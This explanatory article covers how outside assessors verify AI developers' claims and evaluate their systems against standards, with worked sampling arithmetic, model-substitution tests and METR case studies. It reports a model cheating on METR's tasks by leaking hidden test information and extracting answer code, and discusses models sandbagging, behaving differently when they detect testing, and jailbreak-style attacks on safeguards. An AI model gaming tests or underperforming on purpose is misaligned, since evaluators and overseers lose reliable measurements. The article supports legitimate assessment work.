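# Verification and evaluation in outside assessments of AI developers

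## What do verification and evaluation mean in an outside assessment?

In an outside assessment of an AI developer, people from outside the company examine the company or the AI systems it builds. The companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish a good deal about their own safety work, including test results for new models, descriptions of the safeguards around them, and policies on what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Customers, investors, insurers and governments rely on these publications but mostly cannot check them. An outside assessor can help them through verification, which is finding out whether what the developer says is true, and evaluation, which is finding out whether the developer's systems and practices meet a standard that it did not simply set for itself.

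People use "verification" and "evaluation" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defined them as part of a proposal for regular audits of the leading AI companies. The definitions are also proposals, and nobody is bound by them. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already carry out assessments, and authorship commits only Miles Brundage to every claim in it.

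Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The claim might be a test result, a figure for the computing power a company used to train a model, or a statement about how well a safeguard works. An assessment is any activity that involves verification, evaluation or both. (The paper's glossary also uses "assessment" more broadly, for any effort, however informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. The narrower definition is more useful and applies below.) An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, based on evidence, to assure others that the claims are accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. The "frontier AI audit" they propose must also include both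 verification and evaluation, and the auditor must be a third party with deep access to non-public information. They grade these audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence each can justify.

For example, a developer might report that its safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. Verifying the report means finding out whether that happened as described. Evaluating the safeguards means deciding whether 990 in 1,000 is good enough, and nobody can decide that without saying whose standard they are using.

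### Two senses of "evaluation"

"Evaluation" is the harder word because Brundage and colleagues use it in two senses. In their definition of a frontier AI audit, the auditor evaluates systems and practices "against relevant standards", so the auditor has to judge whether they meet those standards. In the same section and again in the glossary, they define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them, without mentioning a standard.

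AI researchers mostly use "evaluation" in the wider sense. Someone who gives a model a set of biology questions and records the score has run an evaluation, or "eval", even if no one has decided what score would be alarming. In the narrower sense, an evaluation also requires choosing a threshold, giving a reason for it and comparing the score with it.

The wider sense of evaluation also covers part of verification. If an assessor doubts a developer's reported score and repeats the test, the repeat is a measurement, and so an evaluation in the wider sense, even though its whole purpose is to check a claim. Because of this overlap, the two terms are of little use for distinguishing a true report from a good result. From here on, therefore, evaluation means measuring a system or practice and judging the result against a standard, while measuring without judging is called testing or measurement.

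Brundage and colleagues write that the standard can come from applicable regulations, industry best practice or the company's own stated policies. Company policies are an odd standard for an outside assessment, since the company wrote them. Brundage and colleagues insist on standards because a claim can be true but uninformative. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before it released a system, an assessor can confirm that, but the public will have learned very little.

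### Older pairs of terms

Engineers and accountants distinguished between checks of roughly this kind long before anyone assessed an AI company. Assessors with a background in those fields still use the older terms, but no older pair of terms divides the checks in quite the same way as the AI pair.

Software engineering pairs verification with validation. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the usual explanation, that verification checks whether a team is building the product right and validation checks whether it is building the right product. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines the terms more formally in a standard whose latest edition dates from 2024. Under that standard, verification determines whether the output of each development activity conforms to the requirements of that activity, and validation determines whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users'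 needs.

The software pair resembles the AI pair. In both fields, verification is a check against something already written down, and judging whether the thing is any good falls mostly under the other term in each pair. But a software requirement specifies what the product must do, while a developer's claim describes what the product did. Suppose the engineers in the invented example had required the safeguards to block 995 of the 1,000 requests. A software engineer would conclude that the safeguards had failed verification, because they blocked only 990. An AI assessor who found that the safeguards really had blocked 990 would conclude that the developer's report had passed.

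The IEEE standard and the AI vocabulary also classify conformity with standards differently. The IEEE extract reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, places satisfying "standards, practices, and conventions" during development under verification, while the AI vocabulary places it under evaluation. Validation measures a product against its users' needs, which is too narrow a test for a safeguard whose main purpose may be to protect people who never use the product.

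Conformity assessment comes closer. It means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, as a laboratory does when it tests a toy for lead. Two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish its international vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered 17000, defines verification as a "confirmation of truthfulness" based on objective evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), numbered 17029, sets requirements for the bodies that do this work, and under it the object of a verification must be a claim, meaning information that the client has declared. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), a set of guidelines for verification programmes, identifies that condition as the difference between 17029 and the other standards for assessment bodies. Companies already have claims about their greenhouse gas emissions verified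 in this way, and in 2019 ISO/IEC listed artificial intelligence among the fields where such verification might be used next.

In this scheme, the developer's figure of 990 is a claim, the developer is the client, and the assessor confirms the claim or declines to. The scheme also has separate words for activities that AI researchers group together as evaluation. Testing, for ISO/IEC, is determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, which is evaluation in the wide sense. An inspector examines an object and determines whether it conforms to requirements. An auditor gathers information about the object and judges how far it fulfils requirements that someone set beforehand. Inspection and audit are both close to evaluation in the narrow sense, so an ISO/IEC audit differs slightly from an audit in the AI paper, which can also cover only the accuracy of a company's statements.

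ISO/IEC also pairs verification with validation, but distinguishes them by time. An assessor verifies claims about events that have already occurred and validates claims about an intended future use, and validation can establish only that a claim is plausible. The AI vocabulary unfortunately lacks this distinction. The 990 blocked requests are past events, but many safety claims concern the future. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, gives the example of a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". That claim covers everything anyone might later try to do with the model. Brundage and colleagues would count checking it as verification, because their definition includes commitments and the effectiveness of safeguards. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an assessor could establish only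 that the claim is plausible.

Accountants divide assurance work by who does the measuring. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, and it describes two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the accountant, usually the company, measures or evaluates the subject against a set of criteria. The accountant then concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the accountant measures the subject against the criteria and reports the result. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that audits of annual accounts are attestation because management asserts that the accounts are true and fair, and the auditor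 gives a conclusion on that assertion. Its example of direct work is a report under the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act on whether a company kept effective control over its financial reporting.

If the invented developer publishes its figure and an assessor checks it, that resembles attestation. If the assessor sends the requests, counts the blocks and compares the count with a threshold, that resembles a direct engagement. In these cases, attestation corresponds to verification and direct engagement to evaluation, but attestation can involve both when the developer's statement is about a standard. Suppose the developer says that its safeguards satisfy a threshold in some industry code. Checking the statement is attestation, and it is verification because there is a claim to confirm. It is also evaluation, because the assessor has to compare the safeguards with the code to confirm the claim.

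Accountants do not find this awkward, since both of their kinds of engagement use criteria. The IAASB defines a misstatement as any difference, including an omission, between the reported information and a proper measurement of the subject against the criteria. Verification and evaluation are therefore hard to separate when a developer claims to comply with something. They are distinct when the developer has claimed nothing, because an assessor then has nothing to verify but can still evaluate.

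According to ICAEW, many accountants are nonetheless cautious about accepting direct work unless a law or regulation requires it, because it is hard to see how someone who produces a figure can also give independent assurance about it. AI assessors show less reluctance, and much of the work developers ask them to do is running their own tests.

Developers use yet another set of terms for this work. The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments by their function for the developer. In "confirmation", the assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from them. In "robustness" work, the assessor tests the developer's safety claims by other methods, often ones the assessor chooses. In "supplementation", the assessor provides specialist knowledge or extra staff. Confirmation is mostly verification, although it also covers whether a test measures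 the right thing. The Forum left a formal mapping of its terms onto "verification" and "validation" for a later publication. More importantly, none of these functions requires the assessor to apply an outside standard. Confirmation may mean checking the developer's tests against the developer's "internal requirements", and the Forum put assessments of regulatory compliance beyond the scope of its report.

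### First, second and third party

An assessor's independence is separate from what the assessor checks. ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A first party provides that thing or is itself being assessed, like a developer's safety team that tests the developer's own model. A second party has an interest in it as a user, like a bank that wants to know, before signing a contract, whether a model is safe to put in front of its customers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Any of them can evaluate, and any can verify a claim, as ISO/IEC expressly allow in the rules for verification bodies, but an outsider has more reason to believe some of them than others.

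People discussing AI do not always follow these definitions. ISO/IEC classify regulators that enforce product law to protect consumers as second parties, because they represent the interests of users. Most people in AI policy would call a regulator that tested a model a third party. Brundage and colleagues use the term in that looser way when they cite testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as evidence for the value of third-party assessment. Both bodies examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Neither is a regulator, so it is debatable where they fit in the ISO/IEC scheme. Here, an outside assessment can come from a second or third party.

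Control matters more in this scheme than who employs the assessor. ISO/IEC class work as first-party even when an external body does it, if that body acts on the company's behalf and under its control, such as a consultant who performs a company's internal audit. Some of what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation probably falls under this rule. If a developer hires an outside biologist to design a test, and the biologist works to the developer's instructions, the resulting assessment is first-party.

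## How does an assessor check whether a developer's claim is true?

An assessor first establishes exactly what the developer is claiming and works out what would make it false. The assessor then gathers evidence, usually checks a sample of it in detail, and reports which parts of the conclusion still rest on the developer's word. The work often stalls at the first step because developers publish many claims that are too vague to check.

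### Restating the claim

The invented developer's safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. "Our safeguards block 99% of harmful requests" is a much wider claim, even though it sounds the same, because it also covers requests that nobody sent. The assessor has to write out the narrow version in full, including the model version, the date, the source of the requests, who graded the responses and what "blocked" means. If the model refused to give a recipe for a poison but named the ingredients, one grader might record a block and another a failure. The restated claim might read, "On 3 March, version 2.1 of the model, with its standard safeguards on, gave no usable harmful information in response to 990 of 1,000 requests that an outside contractor wrote."

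The version tested matters because developers often have several versions of a model, and a result for one may not hold for another. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to both the final version and a "railfree" one.

Once the claim is this specific, the assessor can list what would make it false. The developer might have recorded fewer than 990 blocks, counted harmful answers as blocks, or tested version 2.0. If the developer ran the test three times and published the best result, the restated claim would still be true, so the assessor should add that this was the only run and check that too. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim.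 The 99% version fails on the last point, because 1,000 requests from one contractor are weak evidence about everything users might ask.

Outsiders cannot verify most published claims. In *From Claim to Check*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhury tested whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility, and only 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. Developers could fix the first two problems by writing more carefully, but readers would still lack access. The 21% is a rough figure because the study is a proof of concept with a custom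 rubric, and it does not measure how many of the claims are false.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, also from ICML 2026, examined 412 claims from 68 model cards (the documents developers publish alongside their models) and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule and Chaudhury used different documents and scales, so their overall percentages are not comparable, but both found that fewer than half of the claims were well supported.

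Some statements about safety are not claims. For *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), software extracted 178 candidate safety claims from model documentation, and three of the authors read each one and kept 56. The software was meant to select broadly, so the 122 discarded candidates do not show that developers were evasive, but an assessor who starts from a developer's documentation should expect to do similar sorting.

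### Gathering evidence

The weakest evidence is a written representation, a formal statement by the developer that the test happened as described, which the assessor accepts. Documents are stronger evidence, such as the test plan and the internal memo that reported the results. They are more convincing if staff wrote them before they knew that an assessor would read them. In interviews, the assessor can ask follow-up questions and compare the accounts of several people, one of whom may mention that the graders changed their rules halfway through. Logs are better still, because they record the time, model version, request and response for each exchange. Finally, the assessor can repeat the work by sending the requests and grading the responses independently.

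This order is only a guide. An interview with a candid engineer can be more useful than a polished memo, and a log is only as reliable as the controls on who can edit it. Assessors usually combine several kinds of evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic provided existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. The internal materials included a draft review of the report by an Anthropic team, which was probably more informative than anything the company would have written for an outsider.

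Repeating a test rarely produces the same number, because models' responses are partly random. If the safeguards have a 99% chance of blocking each request, the standard deviation of the count is √(1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01), or about 3. Blocking 984 to 996 requests in a repeat is therefore consistent with the developer's 990, but blocking 960 is not. Even an exact match shows only that the safeguards can produce such a result, so the assessor needs records to check that the developer ran the test in March.

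An assessor who can only send prompts to a model cannot check every claim. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* classifies a claim as untestable by prompting if it depends on inaccessible internal information, on an evaluation that nobody can reproduce by interacting with the model, or on one isolated component, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places before the user's message).

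### Checking a sample

Suppose the assessor obtains the log of all 1,000 requests but has time to regrade only 100 of them, and the developer misgraded 3% of the results by recording 30 harmful answers as blocks. The true number of blocks is then 960.

If the assessor picks a result at random, the chance that its grade is correct is 0.97. The chance that 100 picks in a row are all correct is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.05. In every other case the sample contains at least one error, so the chance of finding one is

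1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The formula assumes that the picks are independent, as if the assessor returned each result to the pile before picking again. An assessor who never picks the same result twice has a slightly higher chance of finding an error, 96%. The formula also assumes that the assessor recognises every error in the sample. If the assessor overlooks half of them, the chance of noticing at least one is only 78%.

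If a share p of the results is wrong and the assessor checks n results, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With only five errors in the log, a sample of 100 has about a 40% chance of including one. A sample of 100 with no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%, but poor evidence that the log has no errors. If the sample contains one error, the rate could be far below 1% or as high as 5%, and the assessor would have to check more results to estimate the rate more precisely.

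The figure of 0.97 is the chance of picking a correctly graded result only if every result is equally likely to be picked, so it matters who picks the sample. A developer that knows where the errors are can hand over 100 of the 970 correct results, leaving the assessor no chance of finding an error. An honest developer can also hide errors by accident. If it hands over the first 100 results, and the errors began when a new grader joined in the afternoon, the assessor will miss all of them.

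Random sampling does not help if the developer has altered the log. The developer could rewrite the 30 harmful answers as refusals, but deleting records is harder to detect. Suppose it sent 1,100 requests, 110 got through, and it deleted 100 of those failures from the log. The remaining log shows 990 blocks and 10 failures. Every record in it is genuine and correctly graded, so an assessor could not learn from any sample that the safeguards blocked only 90% of the requests.

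Assessors can make this kind of cheating harder by choosing the random numbers themselves, copying the whole log before telling the developer which results they will read, and comparing the number of records with something the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's bill. A determined developer might still cheat undetected. Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor rule out material deception only at the highest of their four assurance levels, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

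The assessor should therefore state in its conclusion what it took on trust. In the invented example, if the sample is clean, the assessor could report that it found no grading errors in 100 results picked at random from the log of the March test. It should add that it relied on the developer's word that the log was complete, that there was no other run, and that version 2.1 produced the responses.

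### Results, processes, commitments and absences

Claims about test results, such as the 990 blocks, are usually the easiest to verify because there is a record and the assessor can often repeat the test. Developers also make claims about how they did something, about whether they kept a promise, and about things that did not happen.

A developer might make a claim about its process, such as that two people graded each response independently. Nobody can rerun the original grading, so the assessor depends on records from the time and on the people who were there. A form signed by both graders would not show that they worked independently. The assessor would want to see two separate sets of grades, with times, and ask the second grader whether the first grader's marks were visible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives an example about training, in which an assessor is given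 a dataset and a model and must confirm or refute the developer's claim that it trained the model on that dataset. The assessor does not have to discover what the training data was, because the developer has named it.

To check whether a developer kept a commitment, an assessor needs the original wording and has to check the whole period it covers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on the companies' public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to publish security details, and this method gives a company with excellent security but no disclosures the same zero as a company with no security.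 The scores are therefore better evidence of how much the companies disclosed than of whether they kept their commitments.

Claims that something did not happen are the hardest to check. Suppose a developer claims to have carried out no undisclosed training runs. One hidden run would refute the claim, but examining a thousand legitimate runs would not prove it. A well-hidden run leaves no more records than one that never happened. Sampling helps little because the assessor is looking for a single event. If one hidden run is among 10,000 computing jobs in a log, a random sample of 100 jobs has a 1% chance of including it, and no chance if someone has removed it from the log.

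An assessor can better check a claim that there was no hidden run by asking the developer to account for all its computing. The developer lists its chips, the assessor works out how much computing they could have done in a year, and the developer accounts for that computing job by job. If the disclosed jobs and documented idle time account for 98% of it, then any hidden run on those chips used at most the remaining 2%. This is evidence against a large hidden run, and it might be enough if a dangerous model would need far more than 2%. However, it depends on the list of chips being complete. The developer might have rented others, or a subsidiary might own some, so the assessor also has to verify that there are no undisclosed chips. That may be easier than ruling out a hidden run directly, because chips are physical objects that someone had to buy, house and power.

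### METR's lists of key claims

Test results often depend on the developer not having done something, such as training a model to do badly on dangerous tasks. If it had, the model's low score on those tasks would be accurate but would understate what the model can do. An outside tester would struggle to detect this from the model's answers, so METR has asked developers directly.

In August 2025, OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" for METR's assessment of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato, replying for METR to a reader on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had redacted the checklist's exact wording from its public report and that the redactions had not affected its conclusions.

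METR published more in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. The report lists five assumptions behind METR's risk assessment and summarises what OpenAI asserted about each. One assumption was that training had not given the model an incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces, the text it writes while working through a problem. Another assumption was that METR's results matched what OpenAI's own researchers knew. OpenAI asserted that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. For the assumptions METR used to forecast future models, the report discloses only that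 OpenAI shared confidential information.

METR stated that it had not independently verified these assertions and assumed they were true, which makes them written representations. It could test a few of them indirectly. It ran the model with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and the model seemed to do worse than with METR's scaffold. That is consistent with OpenAI's assertion that it had not withheld a much better technique, although the test covered only one technique. METR also read the reasoning traces for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. It found none, but described its evidence as weak.

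In 2026 METR extended the questions from single models to whole companies, as its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had proposed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in February and March, for which METR wrote a questionnaire. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) lists some of the evidence METR used, including statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This mattered because METR was judging whether a company could catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning, and a model trained to produce readable reasoning might write a tidy account that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Besides these statements, METR used information about the models' architecture, tests of how well they performed without reasoning, and experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be.

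According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that June, and METR ran a second company-wide exercise from August to October.

The lists do not verify anything, but they are useful because they put the developer on record with specific statements that an incident, a former employee or a later assessor with better access could contradict. Without them, METR would have had to make the same assumptions silently. The lists' usefulness depends largely on their wording. "No known evidence" covers only what the people who answered knew, and in a large company they may not have known much about what another team was doing.

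### Is it the same model?

Even a carefully verified test result is of limited use to customers if they are using a different model from the one the assessor tested. Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect such differences, mostly to catch companies that sell access to someone else's model and quietly substitute a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model. For any two responses to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token, the word or word fragment in which models write. The auditor then averages this similarity over pairs of responses from the trusted copy, over pairs from the service, and over mixed pairs, and calculates

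distance = (average within the copy) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average between them).

If both samples come from the same model, pairs with one response from each sample should be about as similar as pairs from within a sample, and the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a distance is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

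In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking the text and quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test detected the mildest form of quantization much less often. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed by more than a completely different model would have.

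Meta publishes the Llama weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a trusted copy. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that with their leading models. However, the same test can compare a service with its own earlier output, so an assessor could save responses during a pre-release assessment and later compare them with the public service's responses.

Honest providers can also change a model's responses through their choice of system prompts and sampling settings, which control how random the responses are. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers usually do not document these choices. *AgentProv* (2026) found that system prompts caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. A developer may well add a system prompt or new safeguards between an assessment and a release, so if an assessor detects a difference, that is a reason to ask the developer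 about it but does not prove that the model has changed.

*AgentProv* proposes watching what a model does instead of what it writes. The auditor gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a search engine and a calculator, and records which tool it picks over many attempts. This method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. However, *CertClaim* (2026) warns that a provider's changes to the system prompt or sampling settings may alter a model's choices too.

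Failing a test is stronger evidence against a developer's claim than passing is for it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one service's "GPT-5" differed from the official version on two benchmarks. The paper cautions that a pass would not have certified a service as faithful, because the test covers only the responses the auditor collected. A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can answer those with the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to make audits harder to recognise by asking ordinary questions, each only once. The auditor generates several responses with the claimed model and checks where the service's single response ranks among them. If the service is honest, its responses should land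 at every rank about equally often over many questions.

A provider can also substitute the model on only some requests, which *API-TAIL* identifies as the hard case. If a provider does this for 3% of requests, a sample of 100 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one substitute, by the same arithmetic as for the misgraded results. But an assessor can't usually recognise a cheaper model's response by reading it, as they could a misgraded result. They have to detect a slight shift across the whole set, and the method in *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights to do so. For a closed model, that means working inside the developer or with its help. An assessor with that access could also compare the weight files directly, but would then need evidence that the public service was running the file they had checked.

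## How does an assessor judge a system or a company against an outside standard?

After confirming that a developer's safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, an assessor still has to decide whether that is good enough. The assessor chooses a standard, turns it into a measurable threshold, works out how to elicit the system's full capabilities, runs the test, compares the result with the threshold, and decides what conclusion the result supports. Assessors follow the same steps with different evidence when they evaluate a company practice, such as how the company decides whether to release a model.

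Choosing the standard is often the hardest step, because few standards for AI are specific enough to apply.

### Where standards come from

The law is the natural first place to look for a standard, because developers cannot opt out of it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of the US Congress under which a new regulator would set up evaluations of advanced AI. None of them was law in early December 2026.

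Assessors can also draw a standard from industry practice, but a whole industry can settle on a low standard, and AI developers have not agreed on any. According to the Frontier Model Forum, there are no technical standards for testing the most dangerous capabilities, so assessors design their tests differently and their results are hard to compare.

Independent bodies can also write standards. An early example is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It covers the conditions under which assessors work, such as how much time they have and what conflicts of interest they must disclose, but does not set a level of safety for models to reach.

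Often the assessor is left with the developer's own policy, which may be the only document that sets a threshold for the danger in question. The developer can rewrite that policy at any time. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if they came close to certain danger thresholds. A company might therefore comply fully with this year's policy even if it would have failed under last year's. An assessor who has to use a developer's policy should name the version and say that the company wrote it.

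Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for auditing these companies are detailed enough yet. They suggest that experts write criteria to fill the gaps, and that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. An assessor who hasn't set a limit in advance and finds that 12% of harmful requests got through may then find reasons to set the limit at 15%, which the system would meet. The assessor should also publish the measured rate alongside the verdict, so that readers who prefer another limit can apply it. If nobody can defend a particular limit, the assessor can publish only the measurement.

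### Evaluating a system

In the invented example, suppose an independent body of security specialists has published a standard for safeguards, which allows at most 1% of harmful requests through under determined attack. The developer's safeguards let through 10 of 1,000 requests, which is exactly 1%. This result doesn't show that they meet the standard, because the contractor who wrote the requests worded them plainly, and the standard is about people who are trying to get around the safeguards.

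To make the standard measurable, the assessor must define a harmful request, decide which answers count as getting through, and specify how skilled the attackers are, how long they have, and how many attempts they get at each request. Suppose the safeguards let through 1% of attempts at random. If an attacker tries ten wordings of a request, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. A limit of 1% per request is therefore much stricter than a limit of 1% per attempt. The assessor in the example sends each request only once, which is the more lenient reading of the standard.

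Next, the testers have to attack as well as a determined attacker would. When AI researchers are measuring what a model can do, they call this step elicitation, and it may involve giving the model better tools or more time. When they are testing safeguards, it means looking for weak points. The Frontier Model Forum describes testers who wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation, look for cases where its safety policies conflict, or rephrase a request in a way that its training did not cover. It reports that safeguards may block direct requests but fail against indirect ones. In the example, the testers spend three weeks practising on one set of requests to learn which disguises work. They then write 500 new requests for the real test, because reusing the ones that succeeded in practice would inflate the rate.

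Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, but assessors often have less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, received four, and reduced the scope of its work. If testers fail to break a safeguard in four days, that is weak evidence that it would withstand attackers who have months.

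In the example, 60 of the 500 requests (12%) get through. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. If the true rate were 1%, the assessor would expect about 5 requests to get through. The safeguards do not meet the standard, even though the developer's figure was true.

The interval covers only the chance variation in which 500 requests were sent. It does not cover the testers' skill, and a better team might have got 20% of requests through, so the 12% is best read as a minimum for what determined attackers can achieve. This does not weaken the verdict, because better attackers would only make the result worse. The safeguards would also have failed a limit of 5%, but the assessor could not have reached a confident verdict on a limit of 10%, because it falls inside the interval.

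Showing that the safeguards passed would have been much harder. If the true rate were exactly 1%, there would still be a 12% chance that two or fewer of the 500 requests got through, and a 4% chance that one or none did. By the usual 5% convention, the assessor could therefore conclude that the rate was below 1% only if at most one request got through. That conclusion would apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

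### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity if it measures what the standard is about. Suppose a standard concerns whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the assessor tests the model with questions about pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum uses this example to warn that a high score may reflect only general knowledge of microbiology. Someone making a weapon would also have to plan many steps and carry out difficult laboratory work. The Forum raises a similar doubt about "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model hacks into a practice system to find hidden text. These may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network.

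The difficulty of the test matters too. If every model gets nearly full marks, the scores cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. If every model scores zero, the assessor will get no warning as models approach the dangerous level.

An assessor can check construct validity by asking specialists which steps usually stop people from causing the harm, then seeing whether the test covers those steps. Reading individual answers also helps. Suppose that in 55 of the 60 successful attacks in the example, the model only repeated facts from a school chemistry textbook. If the standard is about useful help, only 5 of the 500 requests, or 1%, obtained it, and the assessor would have to withdraw the verdict.

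A test can measure the right ability under unrealistic conditions. Brundage and colleagues call the match between test conditions and real use ecological validity, and recommend test inputs that represent what real users send. Realistic testing has become harder because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Evaluators told NPR they worry that models will change their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

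This problem affects tests of behaviour most directly. If a model lies less when it suspects a test, a low rate of lying in the test is weak evidence of how often it will lie to users. The problem can also affect tests of capability, if a model underperforms on purpose to stay below a threshold. Some evaluators still think the tests are informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results apply outside the test setting. But he said there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

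### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR runs a model on software tasks that take skilled people many different amounts of time, fits a curve to the model's success rates, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

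METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

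| How METR scored the cheating it detected | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends past five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The standard method gave the narrowest interval, but it depends on METR catching the cheating. It may also underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR added that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so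 the rate may partly reflect the test setup.

The right treatment depends on what the standard is about, so statistics cannot determine it. Stealing the answer is a failure if the question is whether a model can complete long research projects that people can rely on, but it is evidence of skill if the question is whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software.

METR nevertheless judged the model against the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It did not believe that the model met this threshold or could fully automate AI research. METR based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones at software and research. Using other evidence is sensible when a measurement fails, but OpenAI supplied both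 the threshold and some of the evidence, and METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its text.

### Evaluating a release decision

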